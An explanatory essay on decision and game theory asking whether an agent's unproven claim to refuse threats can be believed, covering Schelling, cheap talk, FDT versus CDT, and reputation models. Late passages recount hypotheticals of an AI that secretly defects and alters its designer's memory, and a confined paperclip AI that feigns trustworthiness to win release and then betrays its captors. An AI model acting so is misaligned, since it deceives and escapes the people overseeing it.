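# Whether an agent's claim to an unexploitable decision theory can be believed without proof

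## What does the agent claim, and why does it matter whether others believe it?

Decision theory studies how an agent, which can be a person, a firm, a state or a computer program, should choose among the acts open to it. Game theory studies the same problem when the result also depends on what others choose. Most decisions are unaffected by whether anyone else knows how the agent reasons, but in some cases, typically blackmail, the result depends almost entirely on it. A blackmailer who is sure that the victim will not pay has little reason to try. A policy of refusal (a policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it may meet) therefore protects the victim if the blackmailer learns of it in time and believes it. Because the protection comes from the belief, an agent that would in fact pay has every reason to announce that it would not.

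Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A commitment is a restriction an agent places on its own later choices, and it is credible when others have good reason to expect the agent to keep it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", contrary to the usual assumption that more options can only help.

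His example is a man who wants to buy a house for $16,000 although it is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows the second figure, he has little reason to believe the buyer's declaration that he will go no higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000, so he will walk away, and he only has to show the seller the contract to prove it. This fails if the seller cannot see the bet, or if the seller can find the third party and pay him a modest sum to cancel it.

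Schelling applied this to both threats and promises. A driver who threatens to ram any car that fails to give way would not want to do it when the moment came. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner but fear that he will talk. Both men want the prisoner's promise of silence to be binding, but neither can find a way to make it so. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009), a review of the 1960 book that contains the essay, describes the general problem. A threat or promise may have value only through its influence on what the other side does first. Once the other side has acted, it no longer has that value, and there is no general reason to expect anyone to carry it out.

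### The threat game

The problem can be modeled as a game between a threatener and a target. The threatener decides whether to make a threat. If it doesn't, both players get 0. If it does, the target can yield or refuse. Yielding moves 10 from the target to the threatener. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and the threatener loses 5 and the target loses 100. A yielder is a target whose policy is to yield, and a refuser is one whose policy is to refuse.

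In this game, the threatener follows through by assumption. A threatener free to reconsider would back down, because carrying out the threat loses 5 and backing down loses nothing. This is Schelling's credibility problem again. But threateners can commit themselves too. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an online reference article, describes an enemy who sets up an automatic mechanism that will publish a secret, harming both parties, unless it receives 10 Bitcoin. Once the mechanism is in place, the outcome depends only on what the target does.

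Let *p* be the threatener's estimate of the probability that the target yields. Threatening then has an expected payoff of

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5,

and this beats the 0 from staying quiet only when *p* exceeds one third. (More generally, if success brings *g* and following through costs *c*, the threshold is *c*/(*g* + *c*).) The target's possible loss of 100 appears nowhere in the sum. It matters to the threatener only as a reason to think that the target will yield. In the same spirit Schelling remarked that no threat is too large to deter, unless its very size makes it hard to believe.

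Since *p* is an opinion about the target and not a fact about it, the target's policy and the threatener's estimate can come apart:

| Target's policy | Threatener's estimate of *p* | Result | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | Above 1/3 | Threat, target yields | +10 | −10 |
| Yield | Below 1/3 | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | Below 1/3 | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | Above 1/3 | Threat, target refuses | −5 | −100 |

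A yielder whom the threatener takes for a refuser saves 10, while a refuser taken for a yielder loses 100, the worst result in the table, and the threatener also does badly. Schelling thought that genuine obstinacy might be the target's best defense because it convinces people, but he added that if it fails to convince and the threatener commits himself anyway, both sides lose. Obstinacy also helps only if the target displays it before the threatener commits.

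Some of his examples are commitments of this kind made by targets. Trucks carried signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm and lock system. Yale gave its instructors no power to change a course grade once they had recorded it, so a student had nothing to gain by pressuring them. Neither the driver nor the instructor can yield, and anyone considering a threat can find that out beforehand.

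### Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection

Game theorists use the concept of Nash equilibrium to state precisely why a refusal with no commitment behind it is fragile. A Nash equilibrium is a prediction of one strategy for each player such that no player could expect to do better by switching while the others stick to theirs. Myerson explains that the players could not all believe any other prediction, because at least one of them would then have a reason to depart from it.

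The pair "make no threat" and "refuse any threat" passes this test. A threatener who switched to threatening would get −5 instead of 0, and a target who switched to yielding would still get 0, because no threat comes. But the pair "threaten" and "yield" also passes. A threatener who switched to making no threat would get 0 instead of 10, and a target who switched to refusing would lose 100 instead of 10.

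The order of moves distinguishes the two equilibria. A subgame is the rest of a game from a point at which the players know everything that has happened so far. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the predicted play never reaches. In the threat game, one subgame begins just after a threat. Only the target has a move left, and it gets −10 if it yields and −100 if it refuses. "No threat, refuse" is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, because it depends on a plan that the target would rather drop if it were threatened. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is "threaten, yield".

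Myerson credits Schelling with drawing game theorists' attention to the role of commitment. John von Neumann had reduced games that unfold over time to a single stage at which each player picks a complete plan, which hides the timing that separates the two equilibria. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much of the later work on timing and information, acknowledged that Schelling was the first to point out how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments.

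A commitment repairs the defect. If the target can first destroy its own ability to yield while the threatener watches, the threatener knows that a threat would be refused and would bring it a certain loss of 5. It therefore makes no threat, and the target ends with 0 instead of losing 10. A hidden commitment cannot alter the threatener's choice, so it can only turn the target's loss of 10 into a loss of 100 if a threat comes. A target that reasons like this will not bind itself unless it can show that it has done so, and a threatener who follows the reasoning will doubt any commitment it cannot see.

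Promises call for a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The order of the outcomes is what matters. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a philosophy paper on rival decision theories, ranks them from best to worst for a player: defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector. If these are worth 3, 2, 0 and −1 points, defecting earns a player exactly one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. To achieve that, each would have to make a promise that the other had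 reason to trust.

### Two theories of what to do when the threat arrives

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to pick the act with the best expected causal consequences. The agent imagines performing each act, changes whatever that act would cause to change, and holds the rest of the world fixed. Once a blackmailer has made a demand, the agent treats that demand as fixed. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives the case of Donald, whose indiscretion Stormy has discovered. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out and both of them suffer, which is worse for him than paying. A CDT agent in his place pays, and Stormy makes the demand because she can predict this. In the threat game, a CDT agent likewise compares −10 with −100 and yields.

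Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a replacement in *Functional Decision Theory*. FDT tells an agent to pick the best output for its decision procedure, counting the effects of others' predictions of that output. The paper compares the agent and its predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must agree on a sum although neither causes the other's answer. So when an FDT agent imagines yielding, it also imagines a threatener who predicted this and made the threat. When it imagines refusing, it imagines a threatener who predicted that and made no threat. Against an accurate predictor, yielding therefore yields −10 and refusing yields 0, so the agent refuses. It refuses even after the demand has been made, which Schwarz calls insane advice. The advice also depends on a kind of counterfactual reasoning whose details are still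 missing.

The formal difference between CDT and FDT is small. Omitting the terms for the agent's observations and its model of the world, CDT picks the *a* that maximizes E[V | do(Act = *a*)], and FDT picks the *a* that maximizes E[V | do(FDT = *a*)]. Here V is the value of the outcome, do(·) is an intervention that changes one variable along with whatever depends on it, and "FDT" inside do(·) stands for the output of the decision procedure itself.

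CDT and FDT agents differ in the same way when they make promises. In a case that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. A CDT agent, once safe in the city, would see nothing to gain by paying. It knows this, so, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, it cannot honestly say that it will pay, and the driver leaves it to die. An FDT agent says that it will pay, means it, and gets the ride. But this result depends heavily on the driver's skill at detecting lies, because an ordinary driver could not tell the FDT agent's honest promise from a lie.

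Schwarz makes the corresponding point about blackmail. Once the demand has arrived, a CDT agent does better than an FDT agent because it pays the small sum and avoids the large loss. The FDT agent's advantage is that it receives fewer demands, but only if others know it is an FDT agent. Schwarz writes that Donald, the blackmailer's target in his example, would be better off if he were "(known to be) irrational", because Stormy is deterred from blackmailing him only if she knows this about him. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents don't need binding precommitments. That holds in their examples, where the predictor's accuracy is stipulated. Arbital argues for the same family of theories but concedes that in real life others may not be certain which algorithm an agent runs, so publicly visible precommitments remain useful.

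A threatener needs to know the agent's policy for responding to threats, and knowing its decision theory helps only to the extent that the policy follows from it. Schwarz observes that a CDT agent with a vengeful streak, who would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit, also refuses and is seldom blackmailed.

### Threat-resistant and unexploitable

People who say that a decision theory cannot be exploited may have either of two properties in mind, and Arbital has an example of each. One is an organization run by published code, from which anyone can see that it will never give in to blackmail. Its policy is threat-resistant: threatening it is unprofitable for those who know the policy. The other is FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with its opponent's code in hand and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. If its reasoning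 is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. (Immunity to money pumps, series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent and together leave it poorer for certain, is a third sense of the word, and it does not settle whether an agent has either of these properties.)

An agent can be unexploitable without being threat-resistant, or the reverse. A program that defects against everybody is unexploitable, but it might still pay a blackmailer. An agent that refuses every threat might cooperate with everyone and get −1 against every defector. The two properties also depend to different degrees on what others believe. An unexploitable program never gets −1, even if nobody knows what it is. If others do know, they may cooperate with it, which raises its payoff from 0 to 2. But if a threatener believes an agent will give in, a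 threat-resistant policy only makes the agent's outcome worse.

It therefore matters a good deal whether an agent has a policy of refusing threats, claims to have one, or can prove it. Having the policy is a fact about what the agent would do, including in situations that may never come up. Claiming to have it is weak evidence, because an agent that would yield can make the same claim. Even a sincere claim can turn out to be wrong. As Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment*, nations have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the time came to act. Proving it requires evidence that an agent without the policy could not easily produce. In his essay on bargaining, Schelling gives the examples of a reputable doctor's word on one's health and account books audited by a reputable firm. He also remarks that a truth is easier to prove than a falsehood, which ought to favor an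 agent that really would refuse. But the doctor and the auditor report on existing facts, while the agent has to convince a threatener of what it would do after a threat that nobody has made yet.

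## Why is the agent's word not enough?

Suppose a target tells a threatener "I never give in to threats" and offers no evidence. The target may be lying, or it may be sincere but mistaken about itself. Even if it names its decision theory, the threatener may not be able to predict from the name what the target will do.

### Yielders would say it too

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody, and nobody can check it. An agent's unsupported announcement that it refuses to give in to threats meets all three conditions.

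Take a population of targets in the threat game, 20% of them refusers and 80% yielders. The threatener knows these proportions but cannot tell one target from another. If every target claims to be a refuser, Bayes' rule gives

P(refuser | claim) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2,

so the threatener's belief stays where it began. A threat then has an expected payoff of 15 × 0.8 − 5 = 7, and the threatener makes it. The yielders lose 10 each. The refusers, who told the truth, lose 100 each.

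The threatener stays quiet only if it thinks the target is less than one-third likely to yield, so the odds that the target is a refuser must be better than 2 to 1. They start at 1 to 4. Evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a refuser is to produce the evidence than a yielder is. To deter the threatener, the evidence must have a ratio above eight. A claim that everyone makes has a ratio of one, so it leaves the odds at 1 to 4.

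The factor of eight is specific to this example. If a share *r* of targets are refusers, a successful threat gains the threatener *g*, and following through loses them *c*, the ratio has to exceed (*g*/*c*) × (1 − *r*)/*r*. With 5% refusers it rises to 38, and with 50% it falls to 2. Once refusers make up more than two-thirds of the population, threats stop without any evidence, and the remaining yielders are protected too. If following through lost the threatener only 0.5 instead of 5, the ratio in the original example would be 80.

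The claim wouldn't stay informative just because some yielders don't bother to make it. Suppose only one yielder in eight did. The claim would then have a ratio of exactly eight, and anyone who made it would be at the threshold of safety. But the other seven would notice that they could avoid losing 10 just by making the claim, and they would start making it.

Rewording the claim doesn't solve this. Refusers and yielders both want to avoid threats, so in equilibrium every target makes whichever statement brings the fewest, and all the statements targets actually make must bring threats equally often. Across those statements, the threatener's belief that the target is a refuser must average 20%. At least one statement therefore leaves that belief at 20% or lower, and the threatener threatens everyone who makes it. The other statements bring threats just as often, so it threatens everybody.

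### When cheap talk does inform

The argument depends on refusers and yielders wanting the same response from the threatener. When speakers who know different things also want different responses, claims that anyone can make without penalty can carry information. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such claims can carry.

In the simplest version of their model, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and a receiver knows only that every value is equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the number, while the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount *b*. The receiver can't trust exact reports, because a sender who expected to be believed would add *b* to each of them, but vaguer reports can still be informative. With *b* = 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the sender says "low" if the number is below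 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the receiver responds with the midpoint of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so senders with lower numbers prefer to say "low" and senders with higher numbers prefer to say "high". The cutoff is 1/2 − 2*b*, which reaches zero when *b* is 1/4. If *b* is 1/4 or more, the receiver learns nothing.

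In a 1996 survey of cheap talk, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin distinguished two properties that a statement about one's own plans can have. It is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener believes it, and self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'll drive on the right" has both properties. A yielder's "I refuse" has neither, since the yielder would still prefer to give in if a threat came and wants the threatener to believe the statement anyway. A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma also has neither, since a player whose partner believes the promise gets 3 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it, and wants the partner's trust in both cases.

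Robert Aumann showed in 1990 that a statement can be self-committing and still give the listener no information. In his example, two players each choose a bold or a safe action. Each gets 9 if both are bold and 7 if both are safe. If only one is bold, that player gets 0 and the safe one gets 8. An agreement to be bold is self-committing, because a player who expects the other to be bold does best by being bold too. But a player who intends to be safe also wants the other to be bold, since that brings 8 instead of 7. That player would also propose the agreement, so Aumann argued that the proposal is no evidence of what the proposer will do.

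Cheap talk can be credible even between a blackmailer and a victim who has decided to pay. The victim can say which account holds the money, and the blackmailer can believe it, because both want the payment to go through.

### A decision theory is not a policy

The target might instead say that it runs FDT, which many people take to mean that it refuses threats. *Iran and FDT*, an online essay on why a state that refuses to concede can still do badly, says FDT provides one of the strongest formal arguments for never giving in to blackmail. A commenter objects that FDT gives this advice only against agents that simulate the target well enough and act on the result, and that these conditions almost never hold.

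In the threat game, the commenter is right about the theory. Suppose a policy of yielding brings a threat with probability *a* and a policy of refusing brings one with probability *b*. The expected losses are 10*a* and 100*b*, so an FDT agent refuses only if refusing makes a threat less than a tenth as likely. Consider a threatener who predicts correctly 95% of the time and threatens only those it expects to yield. The expected loss is 9.5 from yielding and 5 from refusing, so the FDT agent refuses. If the threatener is right only 80% of the time, the expected loss is 8 from yielding and 20 from refusing, so the agent yields. It also yields to a threatener who sends the same demand to everyone, because then *a* and *b* are equal. So even a threatener who fully believes that the target runs FDT can't tell whether it will refuse without also knowing how accurate the target thinks the threatener's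 predictions are.

A blackmailer would also need to know what the target counts as a prediction. FDT ignores what Yudkowsky and Soares call mere statistical correlation, such as two calculators in different cities happening to be the same color. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting people don't involve anything like running their algorithm. A predictor might know only that someone is Scottish and that Scots tend to choose a certain way. MacAskill argues that FDT, on its most natural reading, treats this as mere correlation and recommends what CDT recommends. If so, an FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who picked victims by nationality.

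MacAskill also imagines a series of cases that change in small steps from a simple physical cause to a full predictor. FDT's advice has to flip somewhere along the series, and he finds it implausible that such a small change could matter so much. Anyone trying to predict what an FDT agent will do would have to know where the advice flips.

An agent's claim to follow CDT is no better guide to whether it will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who hears a rumor of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and sends the homeowner a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor explains in the letter that it wrote because exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner won't. Paying cannot remove termites, so a CDT agent refuses, as does an FDT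 agent, but the CDT agent pays in ordinary blackmail. An agent can also refuse for reasons unrelated to decision theory. *Iran and FDT* attributes Iran's refusals to revolutionary ideology and to what its rulers would lose at home if they appeared to submit.

### Could anyone prove that a program runs FDT?

Even when the target is a program, a proof can settle the matter only if there is an exact statement to prove, and Schwarz doubts that FDT supplies one.

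Logic determines what a fixed procedure outputs on a given input, so when an FDT agent imagines its procedure giving any other output, it is supposing something impossible, as if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Schwarz lists several problems with this. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition, so the agent could conclude both that there would be no threat if it refused and that there would be one. The agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which rules the supposition out, so the beliefs it reasons with no longer obey the laws of probability. If FDT gives one answer in problem P and another in problem P′, it is also unclear whether the agent may imagine changing the first answer while keeping the second fixed. This could decide the whole policy of a target that faces many slightly different demands, because it determines whether imagining one payment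 means imagining payments to every similar blackmailer.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason from impossible suppositions, but they regard the difficulty as technical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although it may well be true. They also argue that an FDT agent only has to work out how others' predictions would change with its output, not handle impossible suppositions in general. Their formula takes as input a graph of what depends on the agent's procedure, and they say finding these dependencies from observation is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

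*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) likewise treats FDT as an operation on a graph of the decision problem. Given the graph, others can check whether a program performs the operation, but two programs with different graphs could both pass and still respond differently to the same demand. Until there is an account of which graph is right, "this program runs FDT" is too vague to prove. MacAskill goes further and calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

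The claim "this program refuses these threats" is different because it can be checked without taking a position on impossible suppositions. A short program might read a demand, check whether it is on a list of forbidden kinds, and return "refuse" if it is. Anyone who can read the program can confirm that it does this. But somebody has to describe the forbidden demands exactly, and the result covers nothing that the description leaves out.

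MacAskill also objects that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the two machines compute different things, but if it means the opposite abroad, they compute the same thing in different notation. He concludes that the algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret the outputs, though he allows that philosophers are still working on better accounts of physical computation. Even if he is right, this hardly affects an agent's claim that it will refuse blackmail, because the blackmailer wants to know whether the money will arrive, and that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the symbols.

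### The case for paying once the threat has arrived

Even if the threatener predicts well enough for FDT to recommend refusing, there is a serious argument for paying once the demand arrives, and the target may come to accept it.

Schwarz imagines that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if exposed, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but not infallible predictor, so people who would refuse occasionally receive a demand. You are certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. It may be true that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but you are already being blackmailed, and nothing you choose can change that.

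In MacAskill's starker example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, whose error rate was one in a trillion trillion, left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box and therefore put the bomb in the left one. If she had expected you to take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. You are the last person alive, so nobody will ever learn from what you do. FDT tells you to take the box with the bomb, because an agent whose procedure outputs "left" will almost always find that box empty and save $100. MacAskill thinks this breaks a rule that any plausible theory should respect, which is to choose the best option when you know exactly what each one will bring.

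Defenders of FDT reply that critics should judge the procedure behind an act rather than the act itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to a course of action in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had, and that agents who do so end up better off. A reader of Schwarz's blog quoted him a different argument, that when you consider a demand, you might be the real target or only the hypothetical one whose behavior the blackmailer is working out, and your decision to pay or refuse determines which. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that he sees no argument there for letting the history of a situation affect the choice within it. He also admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

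The threatener doesn't need to know who is right about FDT. Against a threatener with 95% accuracy, a target that always refuses loses 5 on average, and one that always yields loses 9.5. But the refuser's whole loss comes from the one time in twenty when it is threatened anyway and must accept a loss of 100 when it could lose 10. If it refuses because of an argument for FDT, it has to keep believing that argument when acting on it leads to the largest loss, whereas a target that refuses out of pride has no argument to reconsider.

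### A sincere agent can be wrong about itself

In the case of the dying hitchhiker, the CDT agent is left in the desert because the driver would detect that its promise to pay is a lie. Yudkowsky and Soares get this result by assuming that the agent is smart enough to know what it would do after reaching the city. Without that assumption, a CDT agent that wrongly expected to pay could promise honestly, pass the test, get the ride and then keep the money. The driver can tell whether the agent believes its promise, but not whether it will keep it.

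Suppose that the threatener in the threat game has a perfect lie detector. Every refuser passes, and every yielder who lies fails. Yielders who sincerely believe they are refusers also pass, and better lie detection could not catch them because they are not lying. If they make up a share *m* of all yielders, passing the test has a likelihood ratio of 1/*m*. With 20% refusers in the population, this ratio must exceed eight to deter the threat, so *m* must be below one in eight. If a quarter of yielders are mistaken about themselves, someone who passes is only 50% likely to be a refuser, and the threat still has a positive expected payoff of 2.5.

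An agent can be wrong about its own decision theory in several ways. A policy covers situations that the agent may never have met, so its opinion about what it would do in them is a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares note that with a realistic model of the world the formulas for CDT and FDT would be intractable, so actual agents can only approximate them. An agent may sincerely endorse FDT and still not know what its approximation will recommend when someone blackmails it. Some defenders present FDT as a commitment to do whatever one would have bound oneself to do beforehand. One of them accepts that whether a human being could keep such a commitment with their life at stake is an empirical question.

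Organizations and programs may also fail to act as they say they will. A government that announces it will not give in to threats may be out of office when one comes. The part of a program that describes its behavior may not be the part that responds to threats. Wei Dai, who proposed a forerunner of FDT, described an extreme case. A designer pretends to accept the arguments for cooperation but secretly builds an AI that defects. The AI then alters his memory so that he believes he built a cooperative one. He now vouches for it in good faith, and no evidence remains that he is wrong.

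### Can similar reasoners rely on each other without inspection?

Some decision theorists think an agent's own reasoning already gives it evidence about others who reason as it does. Dai disputed this in an online exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky was defending timeless decision theory (TDT), which *Cheating Death in Damascus* names as the predecessor of FDT.

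Dai posed the problem in a comment on his own post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Two skilled people each design an AI to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The AIs can't see each other's source code, and each designer receives whatever their AI scores. Dai thought the designers should make their AIs defect, even if that meant adding an exception to an otherwise elegant algorithm. Neither designer's choice affects the other's, and defecting always scores one point more.

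Yudkowsky replied that Dai was contradicting himself by working out what any smart designer would do, applying the answer to both designers, and still claiming that their decisions were independent. Yudkowsky said the decisions are physically independent but closely linked logically, much as two people who do the same sum in different galaxies will get the same result. Anyone who assumes that the other player's choice stays fixed while their own varies is assuming the conclusion. He added that if the first three encounters between alien civilizations all ended in mutual cooperation, everyone would expect the fourth to end that way too, although nothing physical connects the encounters.

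Dai's main objection was a version of the imitation argument. Suppose everyone accepts Yudkowsky's reasoning except one designer, who claims to accept it but builds a defector. That AI beats all the others. Yudkowsky answered that this works only while such designers are rare and unpredictable. If they became common, he said, TDT agents would be too unsure of whom they were facing and would defect against each other as well.

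We can find the point at which this happens from the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 3 and −1 when only one player defects). Let *s* be the share of opponents whose choice matches one's own, and suppose that all the others defect. Cooperating brings 2*s* − (1 − *s*) = 3*s* − 1 on average, and defecting brings 0, because the matching opponents would defect too. Cooperating is therefore better if *s* is above one-third. But a hidden defector in the same population gets 3*s*, one point more than the cooperators at every value of *s*. Both men's claims hold in this model: matching reasoners do well to cooperate if there are enough of them, and a defector who can pass for one does better still. Dai noted that if defectors can use their gains to multiply or gather resources, the required share rises to nearly one.

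Dai and Yudkowsky did not settle how often agents would reason alike. Dai came to think that the answer depends on how many designers share each intuition, and said he found logical correlation hard to think about. Yudkowsky agreed that a pure CDT agent would change itself to cooperate only with those who see its code after the change. He also held that a TDT agent should defect against an opponent whose choice doesn't depend on the TDT agent's. Agents known to be copies of each other have a strong case for mutual reliance, but neither agent's word establishes that they are copies. The argument helps the target of a threat even less. A threatener who reasons like the target may predict it better, which helps a target that would refuse and hurts one that would yield, but the target's claim adds nothing to the prediction.

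Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on FDT, has himself argued against the idea that agents of this kind are cooperative by default. They cooperate when it gets them more of what they want, and in a single Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, they defect. (He allows an exception if they expect mostly to meet opponents who would punish them for exploiting the rock, which is another way in which the theory's name leaves the behavior open.)

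His main example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Some humans have it locked up and consider releasing it in return for half of the universe's resources. The AI has a reason to keep the bargain only if the humans' decision depends on whether it will. The humans might look over its code, conclude that it seems to follow the right sort of decision theory, and release it on a guess that it is 50% likely to keep the bargain. But then they would have released a traitor with similar code just as readily, so the AI loses nothing by betraying them. The AI would benefit from being easy to understand, but it would benefit more from seeming easy to understand while planning to cheat. As long as parts of its mind remain obscure to the humans, a traitor could give them any argument that it can.

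Soares adds that the AI could hide a password in one of those obscure parts and cooperate only with minds perceptive enough to find it. The AI would cooperate with a superintelligent alien that read the password but not with the humans, although both had correctly identified the AI's decision theory.

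## Can a track record or a costly signal take the place of proof?

An agent that nobody believes can still refuse a threat in public and let later threateners find out. Refusing leaves the target far worse off than yielding would, so an agent with a long record of refusals seems more believable than one that only announces a policy.

### The chain-store paradox

Game theorists have analyzed the value of such a record using shops instead of blackmailers. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a chain with branches in, say, 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war. A price war leaves both worse off than sharing, but the rivals in the remaining towns will see it. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few rivals that open shops to deter the rest.

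Backward induction, which solves a game from its last move to its first, gives the opposite answer. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the rival, knowing this, opens a shop. Nothing the chain does in the second-last town can change that, so it shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten found the conflict between this result and plausible behavior disturbing. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, asks what the next rival should expect if 1,000 are due and the first 100 all entered and met price wars. Backward induction still predicts that the chain will share the market with the next rival, even though the same prediction was wrong for the first 100.

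A target that everyone knows will yield is in the same position as the chain. If it faces 20 threateners in a row, it yields to all of them and loses 200.

### A small chance of meeting a real refuser

Two papers in the same 1982 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* resolved the paradox by making the rivals uncertain about the chain's payoffs. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) gave the rivals a slight suspicion that the chain was "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than share. If a "weak" chain, which has the ordinary payoffs, ever shares, it reveals that it is weak and every later rival enters. It therefore fights early rivals just as a strong chain would, and those rivals expect this and stay away.

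In the main example, a rival gains 1/2 if the chain shares and loses 1/2 if it fights, and the rivals start out thinking the chain is 10% likely to be strong. They all stay out until three towns remain. A weak chain would then fight only one time in three, so the total chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, which is low enough for the rival to enter. If the chain does fight, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is strong to 0.1/0.4, or 25%. A second fight in the next town would raise it to 50%. In the last town a weak chain always shares. Even if the rivals start out thinking the chain has only a one in a thousand chance of being strong, they stay out while more than ten towns remain.

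Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result by starting from a different doubt about the chain. Their chain certainly dislikes price wars, but its rivals think it might be following a simple rule such as "always fight". As this doubt shrinks toward zero, price wars become vanishingly rare, but the fear of them still keeps rivals out. Milgrom also pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that every rival may know the chain is weak. As long as they aren't sure that the others know it too, the chain has a reason to fight to impress the others.

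Threats are a harder case than shops. Kreps and Wilson mostly assume that the chain gains more by keeping one rival out than it loses in a fight. In the threat game, the target loses an extra 90 by refusing and saves only 10 by deterring a later threat, so a yielder who imitates a refuser must expect to deter more than nine later threats. Kreps and Wilson found that imitation still works in such cases if the series is long enough, but the yielder must also be patient. If the yielder values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *δ* of the same payoff now, permanent safety is worth 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*). This exceeds 90 only when *δ* is above 0.9, so a less patient yielder gives in to the first threat.

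### How many refusals does it take?

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result. One long-lived player meets a sequence of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen all the earlier play. The long-lived player's Stackelberg strategy is the pure (non-random) strategy it would most like to commit to. If the opponents assign any positive probability to the player always using this strategy, then its payoff in every Nash equilibrium exceeds a lower bound. As the player becomes more patient, that bound approaches the payoff it would get if it could commit.

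The proof depends on how often the opponents can be wrong. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) explains that without any doubt about the player's type, the game after any history is identical to the original one, so past conduct gives no reason to expect more of the same. Once a committed type is possible, every surprise makes that type more probable. Its probability cannot exceed 100%, so opponents can be surprised only a limited number of times.

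In the threat game, a threatener makes a threat only if it thinks the chance of refusal is at most two-thirds. A true refuser always refuses, so by Bayes' rule each refusal multiplies the probability that the target is a true refuser by at least 3/2. If that probability starts at 20%, three refusals raise it to at least 30%, then 45%, then 67.5%, and the threats stop. A target that always refuses, even an imitator, therefore loses at most 300, however long the series lasts. A known yielder loses that much in 30 rounds. With a discount factor of *δ*, the imitator's average loss per round is at most 100(1 − *δ*³), which is about 3 when *δ* is 0.99 and 27 when *δ* is 0.9, compared with 10 for a known yielder. If only one target in a thousand is a true refuser, it may take 17 refusals to stop the threats, for a total loss of 1,700.

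Levine and Fudenberg proved their result for games in which both sides move at once. They warned that other games need a modified version, because opponents may be unable to tell two strategies apart. This does little harm in the case of threats, since the target's policy stays hidden only while nobody threatens the target, which is what the target wants. The problem is serious for promises, because if no driver ever picks up the hitchhiker in the desert, no driver learns whether the hitchhiker pays.

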